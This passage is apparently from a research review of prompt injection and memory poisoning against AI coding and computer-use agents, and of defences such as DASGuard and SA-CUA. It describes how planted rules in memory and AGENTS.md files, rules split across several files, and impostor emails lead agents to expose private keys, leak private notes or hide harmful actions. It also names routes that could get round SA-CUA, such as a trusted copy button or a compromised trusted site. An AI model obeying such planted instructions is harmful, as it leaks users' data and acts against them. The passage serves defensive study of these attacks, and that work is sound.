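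Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tried to use outside content to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own memory files, and rarely succeeded. They explored this only briefly and published no rate, so their result cannot be compared directly with the higher planting rates in the other tests. But those tests favoured the attacker, because AutoRedClaw kept only cases that had worked and the user asked for the new rules in the main *MemHarmBench* cases. How often an ordinary document can plant a rule in a current agent is still unknown.

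An attacker can also poison a file without persuading the model to do it. Gadgil and colleagues describe a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious npm package changed Claude Code's memory files directly, a method Anthropic has since blocked. They also cite a report by the security company Snyk about malicious skills that poisoned the memory and SOUL.md files of OpenClaw users.

### Refusing a rule without removing it

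Gadgil and colleagues focused on what happens after a file is poisoned. They planted three instructions in the files of a fictional software engineer, then gave the agents ordinary tasks, with ten trials for each combination. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex.

| Planted instruction | Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add code that exposes a private key | 0% | 80% | 0% | 30% |
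| Install a package version with known flaws | 90% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Recommend a certain credit card | 0% | 10% | 100% | 40% |

The stronger models rejected the obviously dangerous instruction but usually accepted the package, which looked like a normal project requirement. A single overall rate would hide this. (The zero for GPT-5.2 on the package is not evidence of caution, since the model accepted the instruction but did not run the installation.)

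Refusing a planted instruction did not always remove it from the file. When the researchers ran three consecutive sessions with the same planted instruction, Opus 4.7 left it in the file in 96.7% of sequences, averaged over the three goals. In the credit-card case, it often warned the user and offered to delete the rule. Asking first is reasonable because deleting a user's settings without permission can also do harm. But if the user ignores the warning, a weaker model may load the same file later.

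Some agents made the problem worse while tidying up. GPT-5.2 moved the package instruction into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the folder. Haiku 4.5 exposed the private key in 60% of first sessions and in every later one. Gadgil and colleagues think the rate rose because the code Haiku had already written made the step look like established practice in the project.

An agent can also copy a poisoned memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) placed one poisoned result in a series of tasks and traced it through five memory systems, which decide what an agent stores and retrieves. When the agent obeyed the poisoned instruction, its record of that task could enter memory as a new entry, which would remain even if the original were deleted. All five systems were vulnerable, though to very different degrees.

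Poisoned memories can still work after an agent has done unrelated tasks. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests on Claude Code, four ordinary sessions between planting and triggering the memory reduced the success rate of the whole attack only from 35% to 30% with GPT-5. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the calendar rule still worked in about 90% of trials on both agents after five harmless interactions, but the email rule's success rate on OpenClaw fell from 36.7% to 10%.

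*SynChain* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper decline. Without defences, success fell from about 99% when the harm came in the first task to about 1% when it had to wait until the fifth. The paper attributes this drop to the summarising and shortening of memory between tasks. A rule that stays unchanged in AGENTS.md avoids much of that loss. The attacker in *SynChain* is also different, because they tamper with the model before anyone installs it, for example by publishing a maliciously trained version. The model then writes poisoned skills and memories during ordinary work, with no malicious document involved. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can only supply content.

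### Instructions split across several files

An attacker can split an instruction across files so that no single file looks harmful. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, May 2026) presents ClawTrojan, a test of such attacks. In the paper's example, a project note lists a short diagnostic section as a requirement for release reports. A settings file later defines that section as text copied from the user's private notes. When the user asks for a release report, the agent may copy the private text into a shared document.

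ClawTrojan has 339 attack chains, with 919 malicious steps in total, set in a simulated OpenClaw workspace. GPT-5.4 carried out 95.5% of the malicious steps, and it completed all of them in 89.1% of the chains. It resisted every attack that Tan and colleagues tried from two older tests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which don't require an instruction to persist in local files.

The contrast exaggerates how much the files add. Tan and colleagues tested each new chain on GPT-5.4 and repaired it if the attack failed, so a high rate on that model was almost guaranteed. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which they do not mention using for repairs, is a better guide to how well the attacks work on other models. It carried out 88.0% of the steps and 74.3% of the full chains.

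The full-chain rate also combines results from separate runs. Each step starts from a prepared copy of the workspace in which the earlier steps have already happened, and a chain counts as successful if every malicious step works from its own copy. In a real attack, the agent might store a rule in slightly different words or in another file, which might make the next step fail.

### Tracing a rule to its source

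Tan and colleagues also built a defence, DASGuard, that uses provenance. It sits in the harness and examines each file change or outside action before it takes effect. For a file change, it first makes the edit on a temporary copy and looks for new text that could direct the agent's later behaviour. It gives each passage $s$ a score:

$$D(s) = \max\{R(s),\, E(s),\, M(s)\}$$

Here $R$ measures whether the passage matches a written rule, $E$ how closely its meaning resembles known examples, and $M$ whether it matches something DASGuard has flagged before. The score is the highest of the three, so a single strong match is enough to make it high.

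DASGuard then traces a suspicious passage to its source. It keeps the instruction if the user clearly authorised it. If the instruction came from an untrusted source, DASGuard can remove it or rewrite it as a quotation before saving the file. It blocks unauthorised outside actions completely, since a sent message cannot be undone. In the release-report example, DASGuard would let the agent read the project note while preventing an outsider's text from becoming a standing rule.

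With DASGuard, GPT-5.4 carried out 15.8% of the malicious steps and 5.9% of the full chains. The next best defence Tan and colleagues tested was an adaptation of CaMeL, which restricts how data can flow between actions. With that defence, the rates were 74.3% and 52.5%. Most of DASGuard's effect came from its source labels. When they were removed, the agent carried out 92.7% of the malicious steps, compared with 20.1% when the record of earlier steps was removed.

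DASGuard also interfered with 13% of harmless steps, whereas about 1% were judged failures without any defence. These figures come from only 92 steps in 23 chains, so the rate in a real office could be quite different. Tan and colleagues suggest sending doubtful cases to the user, which would reduce wrongful blocking but add approval requests.

DASGuard's evaluation did not include attackers who knew how it worked. Such an attacker could write a rule in the specialised language of the user's own project, or spread it over more files. When labelling sources, DASGuard also treats text already in the workspace as clean unless it overlaps with something flagged earlier. A package that wrote directly to a memory file, as in Cisco's demonstration, would bypass the agent's own file operations, and the poisoned text could look like an ordinary part of the workspace.

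## Defences: trained resistance, warnings and separation of untrusted content

DASGuard checks changes to files without modifying the model. Most agents in use instead rely on training the model to resist injected instructions, often with classifiers, separate models that screen text for attacks. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, point out that neither defence is guaranteed to stop a sophisticated injection. How often an injection succeeds depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries.

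### A contest for attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with help from AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes, and offered $40,000 in prizes. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, all of which now have successors.

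Eight of the 41 scenarios involved computer use, and ten of the models could process the images needed for them. Attackers succeeded in 3.13% of computer-use attempts, compared with 4.82% against agents that call tools and 2.51% against coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both resisted attacks better when they used tools. The attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 16.2% in computer use and 8.9% in tool use, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it was 1.1% and 0.6%.

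The rates look low partly because they count every attempt, including drafts that participants abandoned without submitting for judging. A real attacker may need only one success. Across all three kinds of agent, 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found at least one in each of the 37. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

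Most scenarios also required that the agent's final answer not reveal what it had done. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts overall, but only about half of those met the concealment requirement. A theft like the one in the bookkeeper example would do damage even if the agent mentioned it afterwards.

The attackers could also read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn rather than an estimate of everyday risk.

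The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can beat the most resistant model can therefore reuse the same text widely, which optimised image patches did not allow. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

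The computer-use scenarios took place in small web interfaces for jobs such as moderating content, managing bookings and approving requests. The attacker's text appeared in places such as sidebars and advertisements. The 3.13% is therefore evidence about web pages, and only weak evidence about local documents, the clipboard or chains of actions across several programs.

### What developers report about their own models

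Developers publish their own injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and these results also depend heavily on the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a single attempt against a screen-controlling agent running Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. With 200 attempts, the rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards.

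If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of a dozen attempts would succeed about 90% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost certainly would. The 78.6% figure therefore suggests that roughly a fifth of the test situations withstood every attempt, while many others failed after only a few. A developer would find it more useful to know which situations those were than to know the average.

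Added safeguards have helped more in the browser. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker, one that revises its text after each failure, 100 attempts in each browser environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the company's earlier safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones. These figures are shares of individual attacks, so they are not directly comparable with the 57.1%.

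Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. In a general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, when tested without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products. It also reports that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

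Results from a browser do not apply to the rest of the desktop. *APEX-Harm* is a better source on shared files and on other developers' models, but clipboard attacks remain largely unmeasured. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists pasted text in user messages among the things the model handles differently from Opus 5, but this refers to text a person puts into a request, not text an agent moves between programs.

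Seip and colleagues ran a small test that involved a local file. They tested Claude models against ten attacks they considered hard, using Anthropic's computer-use interface with its default safeguards on. Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times when the user asked it to send a sales report to a colleague. The inbox contained a message from an impostor whose address resembled the colleague's, and Sonnet 5 sent the report to the impostor.

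Ten attacks are too few to show that Opus 5 is safe, because its true failure rate on such tasks could still be about one in four. In the two failures, the agent did what the user had asked but used the wrong address. Training a model to ignore orders from strangers does not teach it to tell which of two plausible addresses belongs to the colleague.

### Approval and isolation

Codex and Claude ask for approval before using each application, but this helps only if the user reads the request. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent sends 40 receipts a week and asks before each one. Over 50 working weeks, the bookkeeper would approve 2,000 harmless emails, and a request to send one with the payroll file attached would look much like the rest.

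People who see the same question repeatedly start approving it without checking, which Seip and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. This could let more attacks succeed. In the tests on Operator, attacks succeeded about four times as often when the user approved everything as when the user refused every suspicious request. Warnings that appear only for particular actions, such as Apple's for pastes into Terminal, interrupt people less often but apply to fewer risky actions.

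Isolation limits damage to the machine the agent runs on, as the container did in HiddenLayer's demonstration. It protects less against theft, because the agent needs data to work on and often needs a connection to send its results. If the bookkeeper copies the whole Documents folder into a virtual machine and connects it to the firm's mail, the invoice attack works as it would on an ordinary laptop.

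Keeping unneeded data off the isolated machine helps. For example, a bookkeeper can leave out the payroll file if the agent only enters invoices. This is harder when an agent does many different jobs, because each job adds files that an attack on another job could reach.

### One model reads, another acts

A more ambitious approach keeps the attacker's text away from the model that chooses the actions. In the basic design, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted content, while a second model reads that content but has no tools. The principle goes back to a 1977 report by Ken Biba, which held that a trusted part of a computer system should not read less trusted data.

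Separating untrusted content is easier when an agent works only through tools, because each file or email arrives as a separate piece of data that the harness can label. A screenshot combines the browser's own buttons, a website's menus and a stranger's comment in one image. Clicks are ambiguous too, because they may land on the site's button or on one that an attacker supplied.

SA-CUA, a system that Seip and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a privileged model and a quarantined model to handle the screen, called the planner and the reader here.

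1. A language model checks whether the user's request is specific enough, and the harness returns a vague request to the user.
2. The harness takes a screenshot, blacks out everything that no rule marks as trusted, and gives the result to the planner.
3. When the planner needs something from a hidden region, it asks the reader and names the type of answer, such as a date, an email address or a package name. The reader receives the full screenshot but cannot act. The harness rejects answers in free text.
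4. The planner receives a name for the answer instead of the answer itself. It can pass the hidden value on to the user but cannot use it in a click, a command or a message.
5. To use the value, the planner requests what Seip and colleagues call endorsement. The harness compares the value with an expectation that came from trusted sources, and releases the value only if they match.
6. The harness checks every action, and refuses clicks on hidden regions and most typing into them.

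Fixed rules determine what the planner can see. The rules refer to the accessibility tree, a description of windows, buttons and text that operating systems provide for screen readers. For example, a rule might mark a forum's navigation bar as trusted. Seip and colleagues count a region as untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. The harness hides any region that no rule covers.

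A language model proposes these rules in advance from a copy of the tree that gives the length of each text instead of its wording. The model can identify a region as a menu, but it cannot read any instructions in the page's text. A final check does read the text, but it can only remove rules, so an attacker who misleads it gains little. The harness then applies the rules by simple matching and reuses them for other pages of the same type on the same site. If it has no rules for a page, the model proposes new ones during the task.

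### A package name from a forum post

Suppose a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text in the terminal and points the agent to a forum thread. A comment in the thread recommends termcolor, a genuine package. The comment is blacked out in the planner's screenshot, so the planner requests a package name from the reader. The reader finds "termcolor", and the harness notifies the planner only that a package name from an untrusted source is now available.

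The planner can then list from memory a few packages that fit the description. Alternatively, the harness can prompt a model to recall the name from the description, without showing it the screen or the value. Ordinary code compares the recalled names with the value. If termcolor appears in both, the harness reveals the name and the planner types the installation command.

The rule for releasing a value $v$ can be written as

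$$\text{release}(v) \iff v \in E(T)$$

where $T$ is the trusted information and $E(T)$ the set of acceptable values derived from it. The attacker may control $v$ but must not be able to influence $T$ or $E$. Showing the name to a second model and asking whether it looks right would break this condition, because an attacker could choose a name that argues for itself.

If an attacker's comment recommends a different package, that name will fail the comparison. If the comment orders the agent to delete a file, it may confuse the reader, which can still return only text in the form of a package name. The attacker can make the installation fail but cannot choose what the agent installs.

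The source of the expectation matters because anyone can register a name in PyPI, the public library of Python packages, so finding a name there proves little. Finding it in Ubuntu's own software archive is enough, because only trusted maintainers can add packages to that archive. For a whole command, the harness checks the program and each argument, then rebuilds the command from the parts that passed.

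Termcolor is an easy case because language models can recall its name reliably. A package released last week or a company's internal tool might have no independent source, in which case the agent could not install it. The check also depends on the model recalling the name correctly. If the model hallucinated a package name that an attacker had registered and posted in the thread, the names would match and the check would pass.

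### Labels on files and copied text

SA-CUA records where each file came from. It treats a file downloaded from the internet as untrusted and hides its contents from the planner. This would include an AGENTS.md file that a website had put in Downloads. The planner can see files that the harness has recorded as the user's own, both in a folder listing and in the program that opens them. If a command prints an untrusted file in the terminal, the harness hides the terminal as well.

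The experiments did not show how accurately a harness could assign these labels. The existing tests keep no such records, so Seip and colleagues set the labels beforehand and marked as trusted the files each task needed. On a real computer, a document the user created may later contain a colleague's edits. The harness also recognises some files by name or window title, so it might treat a downloaded file as the user's own if the two share a name.

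Copied text is less well covered. The harness blocks keystrokes while a hidden element is active, so the planner cannot select and copy hidden text. But Seip and colleagues do not describe a label that stays with text on the clipboard.

This could matter on sites that place their own copy button beside text written by visitors. If a rule marked the button as trusted, the planner could click it and then paste a stranger's text into a terminal without seeing it. The harness normally allows typing in a terminal, so none of the checks described would clearly prevent this attack, which was not among those tested.

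### What SA-CUA stopped and what it cost

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an undefended agent and with CaMeL-CUA, an earlier system that also separates planning from reading. They modified 65 *RedTeamCUA* cases to make the injections less obvious and the user's goal clearer. They also wrote 78 tasks in which the attacker replaces a value the user needs, such as an email address or the location of some software. The results below are for Qwen3.8-27B, with the attack success rate followed by the share of user tasks completed:

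| Test | Tasks | No defence | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified RedTeamCUA | 65 | 46.2% / 95.4% | 0% / 18.5% | 0% / 86.2% |
| Replaced values | 78 | 43.6% / 53.4% | 0% / 18.8% | 0% / 50.9% |
| Attacks on two websites | 42 | 4.8% / 81.7% | 0% / 61.1% | 0% / 88.9% |
| OSWorld desktop tasks, no attack | 36 | – / 58.3% | – / 8.3% | – / 30.6% |
| Web tasks, no attack | 99 | – / 90.9% | – / 9.1% | – / 50.5% |

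An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner, again no attack succeeded against either defended system, and SA-CUA completed 81.5% of the modified *RedTeamCUA* tasks, compared with 27.7% for CaMeL-CUA.

The comparison on those tasks somewhat favours SA-CUA. In 14 of the 65, the user's request was too vague to pass SA-CUA's first check, so the researchers automatically gave SA-CUA a clearer version, while CaMeL-CUA had to work from the original. Without those 14 tasks, SA-CUA still has a large advantage, completing about 91% of the rest compared with about 23% for CaMeL-CUA.

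The 86.2% is probably higher than a new user would get, because Seip and colleagues developed the release checks with these same groups of tasks in mind and wrote extra code to find certain controls in particular applications. On the ordinary OSWorld tasks, which may be a fairer sample, SA-CUA completed about half as many as the undefended agent. It did worst in the mail program Thunderbird, completing 8% of tasks with Qwen and 36% with GPT-5.6-Luna, because it often could not identify the right message in a mostly hidden mailbox.

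SA-CUA is also expensive. In successful runs with GPT-5.6-Luna, its planner processed 7.5 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Storing the repeated instructions between requests reduced its cost to 4.2 times that of the undefended agent.

Most of the protection came from hiding the page. A trial with one run per task removed the release checks and the limits on clicking, and passed the reader's answers straight to the planner. Attacks succeeded in only one of the 65 *RedTeamCUA* tasks and three of the 78 tasks with replaced values. Completion of the *RedTeamCUA* tasks rose from 80.0% to 98.5%. Completion fell on every other test, partly because the planner could no longer use the harness to reveal a hidden comment box or button.

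A user choosing between SA-CUA and a well-trained model faces a trade-off. Opus 5 resisted the ten hard attacks without giving up any tasks, but nobody can say in advance which wording will eventually work on it. SA-CUA has a security argument that covers any wording, but it fails many tasks. Accepting those failures may be worthwhile for someone who lets an agent make payments all day without supervision, but probably isn't for someone who only wants an agent to tidy a spreadsheet.

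### CaMeL-CUA and untrusted content masking

Earlier systems keep the planner away from untrusted text in different ways:

| | CaMeL-CUA | Untrusted content masking | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the planner sees | Only the user's request | The web page, except regions marked untrusted | Only regions marked trusted |
| Effect of a missing label | None, since the planner sees no page | The planner may read an attacker's text | The planner cannot see a harmless region |
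| How a value from the page gets through | As a limited type of answer | As a limited type of answer, or after the user approves it | After it matches an independent expectation |
| Where it works | The whole desktop | The browser | The whole desktop |

CaMeL-CUA's planner writes a complete program before the task begins, including what to do if something goes wrong. This gives strong protection because no later text can change the plan, but the planner has to predict what the screen will look like. In one run, the plan called for a file under a made-up name. In another, the agent typed an installation command into the desktop's search box because no terminal had opened. CaMeL-CUA completed 37.3% of the modified *RedTeamCUA* tasks when the request contained all the details, and 9.0% when the request described the goal more loosely.

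Seip and colleagues adapted CaMeL-CUA to their own test environment and note that their results differ from those its developers published. The 18.5% therefore applies to their adapted version, and CaMeL-CUA's developers might get better results.

Untrusted content masking hides only the parts of a page that the site's owner has marked as untrusted. If the owner provides no labels, a language model can predict them. On 115 web pages and page states that Seip and colleagues labelled by hand, masking with predicted labels left between 36.7% and 44.1% of the untrusted free text visible. SA-CUA left none visible but hid more than half of the trusted elements, compared with about 5% for masking.

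That comparison covers only guessed labels. Good labels from site owners could remove most of the leaks, but few sites have an obvious reason to supply them, and an agent would need them on every site it visits.

CaMeL-CUA and untrusted content masking both restrict the planner to receiving certain types of answer, such as a number or a date. This blocks hidden instructions but not false values. The substituted account number on the supplier's page in the earlier example would pass, because it has the same form as the real one. Seip and colleagues argue that even a single yes or no can lead the planner to take the wrong path.

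SA-CUA would stop that payment, but usually by making no payment at all. In one web task, the user asked the agent to send $100 to a shop whose correct account number appeared only in an untrusted part of the page. The undefended agent completed the payment, but SA-CUA failed because it had nothing to compare the number with. A bookkeeper could solve this by keeping a list of suppliers' account numbers, as many firms already do.

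### Where the guarantee depends on its assumptions

Seip and colleagues guarantee integrity, meaning that an outsider's text cannot steer the agent's actions, but they do not guarantee confidentiality. The planner would never see an invoice's request for the payroll file, but it could still attach the wrong file by mistake or mention private facts in a public post.

The integrity guarantee depends on trusted websites staying under their operators' control. The agent works only on sites the user has listed as trusted, so it cannot browse the open web freely. If an attacker takes over a trusted site or compromises the company behind it, malicious text could appear in a menu or banner that the planner is allowed to see.

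Some of the trusted sources also carry material from strangers. SA-CUA confirms which repository a user means by checking GitHub, where anyone can publish code. Seip and colleagues accept this because many tasks would otherwise be impossible. The check confirms the name but not the code behind it, so a genuine package with a malicious new release would still pass. The malicious repositories in *LivePI* did their harm through code, and SA-CUA could stop them only by recognising the package as the wrong one.

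A compromised contact does less damage than a compromised site. SA-CUA uses the contact book to confirm an address, but does not treat the contact's messages as trusted. In the test where a colleague's chat message contained a harmful step, the harness approved only the part that served the user's request. But if an attacker controls the colleague's real mailbox, the agent will send the sales report to the correct address and the attacker will read it.

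Correct labels matter even more, because one exposed passage can carry an instruction. The rules exposed none of roughly 6,500 untrusted pieces of free text on 160 captured screens, though six would have been visible if the final check had not removed some rules. When the researchers deliberately applied one page type's rules to another type on the same site, 4.8% of the untrusted free text became visible. The harness is designed not to mix rules like this, so the protection depends on it recognising each page type correctly after a site changes its layout.

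The harness also shows the planner many short values, such as prices, dates and reference numbers, even if a stranger supplied them, on the grounds that they cannot contain an instruction. This exception fits poorly with the argument that a single yes or no can mislead the planner. A false price, read without any check, could lead the agent to choose the wrong offer.

All the attacks were fixed before the runs began, whereas participants in Gray Swan's contest could watch an attempt fail and revise it. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who can adapt in this way have beaten defences with reported attack success rates of zero. SA-CUA should withstand new wording better than a text filter, because its planner never receives the attack's text. An attacker who studied SA-CUA would look for an exposed region, a weak source of confirmation or the copy button.

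The last assumption is that the user has made a specific request. An agent cannot check a value against the user's wishes if the user has not expressed any. SA-CUA would return a request such as "follow the instructions on screen", and it should do the same with the *LivePI* request to complete every item in a shared to-do list. The language model that makes this decision reads only the user's words, so an attacker's text cannot reach it. It can still misjudge a request.

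Some requests remain impossible however clearly the user writes them. Seip and colleagues give the example of finding and buying a laptop that meets a certain condition, when the only information about that condition is in the seller's description. The user would have to check the description personally or trust the seller.
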